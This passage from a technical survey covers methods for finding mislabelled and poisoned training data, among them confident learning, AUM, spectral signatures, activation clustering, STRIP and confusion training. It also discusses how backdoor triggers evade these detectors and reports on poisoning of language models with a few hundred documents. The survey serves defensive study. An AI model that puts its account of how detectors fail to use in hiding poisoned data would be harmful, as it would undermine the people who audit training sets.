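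Voting can also help against more poisoning than its guarantees cover. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a set of human preferences, far more than the ten or so changes that a vote among 20 models could guarantee against. Splitting the data into 20 parts still cut the attack's success rate, in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%. Each part had the same share of poisoned examples as the whole set but only a twentieth as many. That may be why splitting worked, if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

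### Rare examples that look like errors

Removing dirty examples from a dataset is difficult partly because useful examples can look just like mistakes. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the observation that most datasets have a long tail. In a training set of bird photographs, for example, a few species and angles are common but most are rare, so many kinds of photograph occur only once.

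Feldman assumes that the learner has no advance information about how common each kind is, and often can't infer the label of a one-off from the other examples. Some one-offs are outliers that will almost never recur. Others belong to kinds that make up about one in $n$ of all photographs, where $n$ is the size of the training set, and will probably turn up again. The learner can't tell the two sorts apart from a single example, so to label the second sort correctly it has to memorize the outliers as well.

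The theorem puts a price on refusing to do so:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \times (\text{one-offs not fitted})$$

Both sides are averages, and $\tau$ depends on $n$ and on how the frequencies fall off. In Feldman's example there are 50,000 kinds, the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and the training set has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/50{,}000$ to the error. With ten classes, a learner that fits none of them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner.

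Memorizing labels can be the best strategy even when some of them are wrong. If an example is unlike any other in the dataset, the network does best to accept its label, provided that label is more likely to be correct than any alternative. But if a husky image is mislabelled and the dataset has hundreds of similar images with correct labels, the network can infer the right label from those, and memorizing the error may do harm.

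Some evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by preventing a network from memorizing individual examples. In an experiment Feldman cites, such a method reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for normal training. These methods usually also add random noise, so the lack of memorization may explain only part of the lower accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorized rare examples can also help with new combinations of features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

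*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, explains that rare examples and mislabelled ones both strongly affect the network's answer on themselves, so measuring this effect can't separate them. A useful rare example also improves the answer on at least one test example. A detector can use that difference only by assuming that the test set is correctly labelled and contains the same rare kinds. Confident learning instead assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an example's class. A strange photograph would then be no more likely to be mislabelled than a typical one of the same class, which is often false of human annotators.

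### Backdoors that look like features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that poisoned examples can be indistinguishable from natural ones. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels alone. The trained network then tended to classify photographs of other things as "cat" when a hat was added. But a dataset could easily contain many cats in hats without any attacker. Natural triggers like this already exist. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image can change its classification to "deer".

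If an honest process and an attacker could have produced the same dataset, no program can determine from the data alone which of them did. Detecting poisoned data therefore requires some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind existing defences, and an attacker can use each one to work out what to avoid.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
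|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's features | Poison designed to blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | A hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones | Some clean-label attacks |
| Features in more examples than the attacker can poison are enough for good accuracy | Rare but useful features |

Voting over parts depends on the last assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues, citing Feldman, say this assumption usually fails because a feature that only a few examples share will be missing from most of the parts, so most of the networks never learn it.

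They propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be a network's average score on examples with some feature when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more such example changes the result. If the trigger is stronger than every equally common feature by a sufficient margin, and a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example accurately enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution of an optimization problem. Solving it exactly is impractical, so the actual detector approximates it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor itself, and a defence would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

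The assumption held for seven of the eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 small networks trained for each attack on random subsets of the data. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so a random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. These were enough for the backdoor to take full effect, so adding one more changed nothing and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Smaller subsets fixed the problem, but a developer who doesn't know the poison rate wouldn't know which size to use.

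The argument rules out a detector that works for every possible trigger, but it doesn't show that real triggers are hard to find. A yellow square in the same corner of 20 wolf photographs, for example, is unlikely to be a natural feature. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data is limited in how well they can hide a backdoor. Someone who controls a network's parameters directly can build in a backdoor that responds only to a secret digital signature, which nobody could learn to recognise from examples. But a network has to learn a poisoned backdoor from examples, so in principle a defender can learn to recognise the trigger too. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples marked as triggered or not, and in practice finding those examples is most of the difficulty.

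### Agreement and conflict with experiments

In both theory and experiments, networks can learn despite huge numbers of random errors, but the two differ on what happens late in training. In the theorem's unlimited dataset, every kind of photograph recurs endlessly, so there are no individual exceptions to memorize, whereas real datasets have many. *Fisher Rank Inflation* reports the same sequence of learning first and memorizing later on CIFAR-10 images that human workers had mislabelled, so the sequence isn't an artefact of symmetric noise.

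Label noise can improve learning when it changes at every training step. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a two-layer network trained on artificial data in which the useful signal is weak. Ordinary training fitted the data almost perfectly but misclassified at least 24% of new examples. Flipping a small random share of the labels at every step made the error on new examples very small. The network can't memorize the flips because they keep changing, and they also stop it from memorizing irrelevant details of the inputs. A mislabelled photograph in a dataset, by contrast, has the same wrong label at every step, so the network can memorize it. In reinforcement learning, too, fresh random flips did much less harm than persistent wrong answers.

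*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a model with a single artificial neuron. It derives how strong a backdoor trigger must be, meaning how much it changes the input, when the poisoned share $\pi$ is small. If the network's features are fixed, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the network learns its features, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, which fits the many experiments in which it barely changed.

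A stronger trigger in the training data can make an attack less effective. If the trigger is very strong, the poisoned examples are easy to classify, so they can have less influence on the model. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses this effect in simpler models, for cases where the trigger's strength is limited during the attack but not in training. The size of a sticker, for example, may set such a limit. Seddik and Seddik use the same strength in training and in the attack, so their model can't show this effect.

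Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the finding that language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of that finding. The poisoned share fell 22-fold between the smallest and largest models in that experiment. Their formula would therefore require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times under fixed features, but the same trigger and the same 250 documents worked throughout. *SilentCall* (2026) describes the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs, where no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they were 49% of the data. The single-neuron model assumes unlimited data, so it includes the share of poisoned examples but not their number. Seddik and Seddik leave training on a finite dataset to future work.

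## Tests of methods that find mislabelled examples

A detector of mislabelled examples scores how badly each label fits its input and flags the worst cases. The main families of detectors compute this score differently, but most rely on a network trained on the same dirty data. This can work because networks learn shared patterns before they memorize individual errors.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) described the method later used to find suspected label errors in the audit of ten test sets. The method first splits the data into parts, four in the paper's image experiments. A network trains on three parts and predicts the labels of the fourth, and this repeats until every example has predictions from a network that was not trained on it and so could not have memorized its label.

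The next step gives each class $j$ a threshold, which is the average probability of $j$ among the $n_j$ examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p_j(x)$$

An example counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts towards the most probable of those classes. Here are six photographs with invented probabilities:

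| Photograph | Label | Probability of "husky" | Probability of "wolf" | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | husky | 0.95 | 0.05 | husky |
| B | husky | 0.85 | 0.15 | husky |
| C | husky | 0.15 | 0.85 | wolf |
| D | wolf | 0.30 | 0.70 | wolf |
| E | wolf | 0.35 | 0.65 | wolf |
| F | wolf | 0.55 | 0.45 | neither |

The threshold for "husky" is 0.65, the average of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.15. The threshold for "wolf" is 0.60. Photograph C is a confident disagreement, because its label is "husky" but its probability for "wolf" is well above 0.60. Photograph F reaches neither threshold. A simpler rule, which flags every label that differs from the network's top answer, would have flagged F too.

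The method then tabulates recorded labels against likely true ones. The "husky" row has two huskies and one wolf. The "wolf" row has two wolves, which the method scales up to three because three photographs carry that label. The estimated error rate is one in six labels, or 17%. Finally, the method ranks the candidates, for example by the probability of the recorded label minus that of the best alternative. C scores −0.70 and F scores −0.10, so C ranks first.

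Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, confident learning identifies exactly the mislabelled examples. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which is usually false of human annotators. Another is that the network's probabilities, however inaccurate, stay on the correct side of the method's thresholds.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, the default version found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of its flags were right. It also flagged about 10% of the correct labels. On the original ImageNet training labels, people checked 500 flagged photographs and found a problem with 58% of them, such as photographs that showed several things or classes that overlapped. The largest entry in the table of counts was 645 photographs labelled "projectile" that probably belonged in "missile". The table also showed that ImageNet contains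 the class "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, twice, which correcting individual labels would not fix.

The method also repeats the systematic errors of the model that supplies the probabilities. With a simple word-based model of Amazon reviews, it flagged sarcastic one-star reviews as probable five-star ones.

### Loss and margins during training

Another method takes less compute because it needs only one ordinary training run. Early in training, mislabelled examples usually have a much higher loss than correctly labelled ones, so a developer could flag the examples with the highest loss. The method assumes that correct labels are easy to learn, so it also flags difficult examples whose labels are correct. It fails if the developer measures the loss after the network has memorized the wrong labels.

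Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, proposed a steadier measure. At each epoch $t$, the network gives every class $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average lead of the recorded label $y$ over its strongest rival across $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i\neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

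If an image of a bird is labelled "dog", training on the other bird images keeps raising its score for "bird", so its score for "dog" stays lower for most of training. Averaging the margins over epochs helps because those of clean and mislabelled images cross repeatedly from one epoch to the next.

Zero would be a poor cut-off because, on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore set the cut-off using reference examples that they mislabel on purpose. In a dataset with $c$ classes, they give a random $1/(c+1)$ of the examples a label that belongs to no real class. The network can fit these only by memorizing them, as it does with ordinary labelling errors. They then flag every example whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the reference examples' AUMs. A second run with different reference examples covers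 those used in the first, and both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the network memorizes much.

At high rates of symmetric noise, the method found at least 90% of the mislabelled examples, and at least 90% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. It did worse at low noise rates, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

### Neighbours and influence

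Neighbour methods compare an example's label with those of the most similar examples, with similarity usually measured using a network's features. If nine of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are labelled "wolf", the label "husky" is suspect. These methods rely on similar inputs having the same true class. They make mistakes when the features capture something irrelevant, such as snow in the background, or when neighbouring examples have the same wrong label.

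Influence methods ask whether an example harms performance on a small set of trusted examples. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $i$, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest, and $g_j$ the gradient for a trusted example $j$. One training step on $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, so the loss on $j$ changes by about

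$$-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

If a husky is mislabelled "wolf", its gradient $g_i$ points roughly opposite to the gradient $g_j$ of a trusted photograph of a similar husky. Their dot product is negative, so training on the mislabelled husky raises the loss on the trusted photograph. TracIn sums $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, over several saved versions of the network and flags examples with negative totals. The older influence function estimates an example's effect on the finished network, which takes a lot of computation because it uses second derivatives. Both methods can misjudge a rare example if the trusted set contains nothing like it.

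In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) compared these approaches by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, on two text datasets with planted errors. The influence methods were unstable, and their accuracy dropped sharply as they flagged more examples. Scores based on the model's confidence worked well on random and asymmetric errors but poorly on concentrated ones, where the researchers mislabelled a dense group of similar texts. The researchers' own neighbour method was the most reliable. With 10% of labels wrong in Snippets, a set of web search results on eight subjects, its detection accuracy was 89% for random errors, 91% for asymmetric errors and 64% for concentrated ones.

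That comparison somewhat favours the neighbour method, because the method looked for neighbours among 1,000 validation examples whose labels the researchers had not changed, while the confidence scores did not directly use trusted labels.

### Why evenly spread errors are easy to find

Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 40% of its wolves are mislabelled. Early in training, a network has learned roughly how often each label appears on wolves but has not memorized any photographs. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the typical margins follow directly from the label frequencies:

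| Photograph of a wolf | Symmetric noise | Asymmetric noise, all "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | $\ln(0.6/0.044) = +2.6$ | $\ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.4$ |
| Mislabelled | $\ln(0.044/0.6) = -2.6$ | $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.4$ |
| Reference example with the invented label | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The gap in score between clean and mislabelled wolves is 5.2 with symmetric noise but 0.8 with asymmetric noise, and ordinary differences between photographs can easily hide the smaller gap. With asymmetric noise, the mislabelled wolves also score well above the reference examples, so the method misses most of them. In practice, Pleiss and colleagues found that their method worked well with 20% asymmetric noise but missed many errors at 30% and 40%.

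Neighbour methods have the same problem. If the mislabelled wolf has ten neighbours, all wolves from the same dirty dataset, the chance that at least five of them are also labelled "husky" is 37% with asymmetric noise and close to zero with symmetric noise.

Input-dependent noise can be even worse. If most labels for one kind of photograph are wrong, as with the distant grey wolves in snow, a detector that learns from them will rank the correct labels as more suspicious than the wrong ones, and moving the cut-off won't fix this. *NoisywikiHow* (2023), a text benchmark, reports that many methods for training on noisy data help with synthetic errors but not with real ones, which depend on the input.

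### Independent comparisons

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested 25 variants of detection methods under the same conditions in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. Each variant could flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, and was scored by the share of wrong labels it missed. A perfect detector would therefore score 0%, while one that flagged examples at random would score 80% if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

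| Dataset and errors | Share wrong | Loss at last epoch | AUM | Margin of averaged probabilities | Confident learning, best of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 20% | 13% | 8% | 6% | 23% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 20% | 13% | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 20% | 49% | 22% | 18% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 34% | 24% | 23% | 37% |
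| CIFAR-10, "worst" human labels | 40% | 16% | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Clothing1M, web labels | 38% | 32% | 29% | 28% | 38% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 19% | 44% | 38% | 35% | 45% |

The most dependable method averaged the network's probabilities over all epochs and then took the margin. It was near the top in all 17 settings, seven of which used tables of numbers instead of images, though other methods sometimes beat it.

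The choice of method hardly matters on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, but on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise the plain loss misses nearly half the errors. One reason is that the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded label. Suppose the network gives a wolf labelled "husky" 0.20 for "husky" and 0.80 for "wolf". It gives a blurred but correctly labelled fox 0.15 for "fox" and no more than 0.05 for anything else. The fox has the higher loss, 1.9 against 1.6, so the loss wrongly ranks it as more suspicious. The margin also depends on the probability of the most likely other label. It is at least +1.1 for the fox and −1.4 for the wolf, so it correctly ranks the wolf as more suspicious.

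Human errors were harder to find than symmetric ones. The best method missed 23% of the errors left after a vote of three workers, but only 7% of symmetric errors on the same images. Part of this difference comes from the lower error rate after the vote, since a few wrong labels are harder to find among many correct ones. But the method also missed 13% at 40% human errors, compared with 6% at 50% symmetric noise.

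Even symmetric noise can be hard to detect if the model performs poorly on the task. Among the seven tabular datasets, all with 20% symmetric noise, the same method missed 0.2% of the errors in a mushroom dataset and 31% in a dataset of fetal heart recordings with only 1,700 training examples.

Confident learning looks worse in this comparison than in its original test, partly because of the limit on flags. In the original test, it flagged about a quarter of the examples when a fifth were mislabelled. Pickler and colleagues therefore also let its default version decide how many examples to flag, and had the averaged-margin method flag the same number. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, confident learning then missed 16% of the errors and the averaged-margin method missed 3%. Confident learning starts from predictions made by networks that had not trained on the example being checked, but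 such predictions often didn't help other methods. On the same data, AUM missed 19% of the errors with these predictions and 8% without them.

Confident learning also did poorly in an earlier benchmark, *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), which tested four detectors on images, text, tables and time series. SimiFeat, a neighbour-based method, ranked first and confident learning ranked last. Errors that depended on the class or the input were the hardest to detect.

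However, they used a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for clean and wrong labels in proportion to how common each is. Because most labels are clean, a detector that flags nothing can score well. At their noise rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, such a detector would score about 97.0, 85.3 and 45.0, an average of 75.8. With symmetric noise, AUM scored within 0.6 points of that average on 14 of 16 datasets, which suggests that it flagged almost nothing in their setup. Confident learning scored below 75.8 on 14 of the 16, presumably because it flagged too many correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the winning method, SimiFeat, scored 76.7, less than a point above the score for flagging nothing.

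*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses 19 text and tabular datasets with more realistic noise, labelled by simple rules that made systematic mistakes. It reports better detection after calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But the experiments used a validation set with no wrong labels, which a developer who needs a detector may not have.

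### Pretrained models as checkers

A model that has never trained on a dataset's labels can't have learned its annotators' mistakes from them. Dang and colleagues tested this idea on two datasets, Snippets and IMDB film reviews, by replacing the features of their fine-tuned BERT with those of Llama 3.1 8B, which they had not trained on either. For random errors in 10% of Snippets labels, detection accuracy fell from 89% to 62%, and on IMDB it fell from 73% to 30%. They suggest that a general-purpose model doesn't separate a dataset's particular classes cleanly. But when 20% of Snippets labels were wrong and the errors were concentrated, accuracy was about 80% with either model, which fits the idea that BERT had learned some of those errors as a pattern.

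Pretrained models have also had limited success at finding errors in the boxes drawn around objects in street scenes, where a box may be missing or misplaced. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several methods for finding these errors using predictions from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. On the Cityscapes dataset, the best method found 47% of the errors, and only 21% of its flags were correct. On KITTI, another driving dataset, the best method found 48% of the errors, and 36% of its flags were correct. A simple ranking by the model's confidence beat the specialised methods on Cityscapes.

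Another option is to train a model to recognise errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a detector trained on copies of Cityscapes with deliberately damaged labels. The detector also found real errors in other datasets, most of them in COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and LIVECell, a set of microscope images. Such a detector depends on the artificial damage resembling real mistakes.

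A language model can also check labels without training on the dataset. VDC, for example, uses a vision-language model to answer questions about an image, then compares the answers with the image's label. For text, the MMLU audit of December 2026 is encouraging, since 91% of the disputed answer keys were wrong. The audit of human preferences in HH-RLHF was much less clear, because the models that checked the flagged choices often disagreed about which were errors. This kind of checking probably works much better for questions with one right answer than for matters of taste.

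These checkers are hard to compare with the older methods. Pickler and colleagues left out every method that needs an outside model, so that all the detectors would work from the same data. A large pretrained model may also have seen a public dataset, including its wrong labels, during training.

### Hard examples mistaken for wrong ones

The most damaging mistake is to flag a correct label because the example is unusual. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, explain when the data are enough to show whether a label is wrong. If an example has many close neighbours and almost all of them share a different label, its own label is probably wrong, but if the labels are evenly split between two classes, neither is an error. If an example has only a few neighbours and their labels differ from its own, it could be mislabelled,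 ambiguous or one of the rare cases that Feldman showed to be worth memorizing. George and colleagues expect detectors to fail in this last situation unless a developer can add more assumptions.

The definition of a labelling error is partly a choice. If inputs with a certain description belong to one class 99% of the time and to another 1% of the time, an example from the second class can still have an accurate label. George and colleagues still call a label wrong if its true probability falls below a chosen threshold, because a developer usually wants the model to predict the common answer. They warn that this definition may not suit work on fairness, where the uncommon cases can be the ones that matter.

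Pleiss and colleagues tested INCV, a rival to AUM that filters data through repeated cross-validation, on the original CIFAR-100 training images. INCV flagged 27% of them, although the estimated error rate in the test set is only about 6%. A network trained on the remaining images got 38.2% of test images wrong, compared with 33.0% for one trained on the full training set, so INCV had evidently removed many useful examples. AUM flagged 13%, still about twice the estimated error rate, but removing those images slightly improved accuracy. Many of them may have been ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

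Detectors can also flag different images from those that people find doubtful. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the CIFAR-10 errors that confident learning found with those that people recognised, and the two sets did not match well.

Deleting every example a detector flags is therefore riskier than the detector's overall false positive rate suggests, because the false alarms will tend to be concentrated among unusual breeds, badly lit images and groups of people who seldom appear in the dataset. Pleiss and colleagues warn that automatic cleaning could create or amplify biases in this way.

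### What human review adds

A reviewer can keep the correct examples and fix the wrong ones, so a false alarm wastes time but loses no data. The detector therefore needs to rank the errors near the top of the list. In CIFAR-10 with the majority labels of three workers, about 4,500 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. Checking 4,500 random images would be expected to find about 400 errors, while checking the 4,500 that the averaged-margin method ranks highest would find about 3,450. Correcting all 3,450 would reduce the error rate from 9% to about 2%.

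The amount of human review needed depends on how dirty the dataset is. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) ranks handwriting samples by how many characters a model reads differently from the recorded transcription. Reviewers had to inspect about 10% of the test samples in the two noisiest datasets, but less than 5% and less than 2% in two cleaner ones. Most flags in a very clean dataset will be false alarms, as they were for MNIST in the audit of ten test sets.

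Sometimes only the person who supplied a label can say whether it is correct. In *Help the machine to help you*, Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) tested a method that asks that person. Students at the University of Trento used a phone app to record where they were every half hour. When the app's model confidently predicted a different location from the one a student had given, the app asked the student to confirm or correct the answer. An earlier version had been overconfident and could keep questioning users' answers however accurate they had been. The newer version asked its questions at seven in the evening to avoid interrupting students, so some had to remember where they had been that morning. The researchers still found it difficult to balance the students' effort against data quality.

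Reviewers make mistakes too. Pickler and colleagues assume that a specialist corrects every flagged error, but flagged images are likely to be harder to label than average. Asking several people costs more and still leaves some errors, since the workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 tended to make the same mistakes.

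## Tests of methods that find poisoned examples

Methods that detect mislabelled examples can miss poisoned ones. In clean-label poisoning, every label fits its input. Even when the attacker changes labels, a network often learns the trigger quickly, after which its loss on the poisoned examples is low. Poison detectors therefore look for other traces of the trigger. Most train a network on the suspect data, let it learn any backdoor, and then examine how it responds to each training example.

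### Splitting each class in two

A network trained on the toy dataset from the first section outputs "husky" both for huskies and for wolves with a yellow square, but it computes the answer differently in each case. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposes activation clustering, a method intended to tell the two cases apart.

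The method records the output of the network's last hidden layer for every training example, sorts these outputs by class and compresses each one to ten numbers. An algorithm called k-means then splits each class into two groups of similar examples. It returns two groups even when the class contains no poison, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether one of a class's two groups was poisoned. The simplest was to compare the groups' sizes. When 15% of a class in MNIST was poisoned, one group held almost exactly 15% of the images, while clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. The second was to score how distinct the groups were, but the scores of clean and poisoned classes overlapped slightly. The most reliable was to train a new network without one of the groups and have it classify the images left out.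 The new network labels real huskies "husky" and most wolves with squares "wolf". This method requires an extra training run.

With 10% of MNIST poisoned, clustering images by the network's features correctly separated 99.97% of them into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the method depends on the network's features. It made no mistakes on traffic signs and film reviews. The method needs no trusted clean data, but at least 10% of the target class was poisoned in all these tests. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes later work in which k-means failed on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a single pixel.

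### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use the network's features but give each example a score. Let $r_i$ be the features of example $i$, $\bar r$ the average over its class, and $v$ the direction in which the features of that class vary most. The score is

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the method removes the examples with the highest scores.

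Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned, the features of the clean and poisoned examples each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts the poisoned examples by 10 units. Along that shift, the variance of the whole class is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 5.75$, so $v$ points along the shift. The class average lies 0.5 units from the centre of the clean examples and 9.5 from the centre of the poisoned ones. The expected scores are $0.5^2 + 1 = 1.25$ for a clean example and $9.5^2 + 1 = 91.25$ for a poisoned one.

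If only 0.1% of the class is poisoned, the variance along the shift is 1.1. Ordinary differences, such as those between huskies indoors and huskies in snow, could easily produce a larger variance, and $v$ would then point along those differences instead.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if their averages are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group. This distance is about $11\sigma$ for 5% poison and about $24\sigma$ for 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the example above falls just short of it.

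The tests on CIFAR-10 added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The method removed all the poisoned images in nine of the 16 main tests. In the worst test, 57 of 250 remained, but the backdoor they created had worked only 74% of the time before any images were removed, so it had probably left a weaker trace.

Spectral signatures need no trusted clean data either, but the developer must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method then removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of these 3,750 images are clean.

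### When half of a class is poisoned

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) found that both methods performed far worse at a high poison rate, even though more poison should be easier to find. The study was small, was done by one researcher, and used a compact network with a visible square as the trigger. The last column gives the chance that a random poisoned image has a higher spectral score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

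| Poison rate in CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success rate | Poison found by clustering | Spectral ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 54.5% |

Tamang's version of clustering flags a group only if it holds at most 35% of its class. At the highest poison rate neither group was small enough, so it flagged nothing. The spectral score also fails, because with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images the class average lies midway between the two groups and both get similar scores. Part of the decline in the last column comes from ranking images within each class, which limits even a perfect detector to about 85% at 5% poison and 78% at 10%.

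This failure matters less than it appears to from the table. The target class had grown to 10,000 images while the others had about 4,500, so counting the images in each class would reveal the imbalance. An attacker also has little reason to use so much poison, because 1% worked nearly as well.

### Predictions that stay the same

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed *STRIP* to check inputs to a network already in use, but it can also check training examples. It relies on the fact that a strong trigger works on almost any image. The method blends the image being checked with 100 randomly chosen clean images, one at a time, and has the network classify each blend. If a wolf is blended with a truck, the network's prediction is usually uncertain. If the image contains the yellow square, the network keeps classifying the blends as "husky" with near certainty.

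The score is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, over $N$ blends and $K$ classes:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{n,k}\log_2 p_{n,k}$$

Here $p_{n,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ for blend $n$. A blend that the network splits evenly between two classes contributes 1, and one that it splits 99% to 1% contributes 0.08. The method flags images with a low average.

STRIP needs a small set of trusted clean images, both for blending and for setting the cut-off. A developer who accepts false alarms on 1% of clean images sets the cut-off at the value that only 1% of them fall below. With that setting, the method caught all the triggered test images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On MNIST, it missed 1.85% of the images with a small square as the trigger. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only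 on certain classes.

The evidence on whether STRIP detects triggers spread over the whole image is mixed. In its developers' test, STRIP caught a large, semi-transparent cartoon covering the picture. *NCCR* (2025), which compares STRIP with a newer detector, reports STRIP scores of 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 for patches but only 0.63 to 0.74 for three less localized triggers. STRIP blends another picture into the image, which may weaken a faint trigger along with everything else.

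### Training that destroys the ordinary patterns

These methods all rely on a normally trained network to identify poisoned examples. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that this fails to use the defender's main advantage, which is control over training after the attacker has supplied the data.

Their method, confusion training, starts with a network trained on the dirty dataset. It then trains the network further on a mixture of that dataset and a small set of trusted clean images given random wrong labels, with more weight on the trusted images. The wrong labels stop the network from linking a wolf's appearance to the label "wolf". But no trusted image contains the yellow square, so the network still links the square to "husky". The method then flags the training examples whose labels the network still predicts,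 although such agreement is normally a sign that a label is correct.

The wrong labels change at every step because the network could memorize fixed ones. After each of several rounds, the method sets aside the examples with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, so poisoned examples make up a growing share of the rest.

Qi and colleagues normally used 2,000 trusted images, which need no labels because the first network can supply them. With only 250, their method flagged up to 21% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 as poisoned. It also often failed with two of the four types of network they tried.

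### Six detectors on the same attacks

In the same paper, they compared confusion training with earlier detectors. Two of these, SPECTRE and SCAn, are successors to the feature-based methods. SPECTRE estimates the normal variation within a class in a way that outliers cannot easily distort, and uses this estimate to make the spectral signature stand out more. SCAn tests whether a class looks like a mixture of two groups, and needs some correctly labelled clean examples. The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each detector found, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the false positive rate on a dataset with no poison.

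| Detector | Small patch | Pattern blended into the image | Clean-label attack | Patch attack built to evade detection | Blended attack built to evade detection | False positives without poison |
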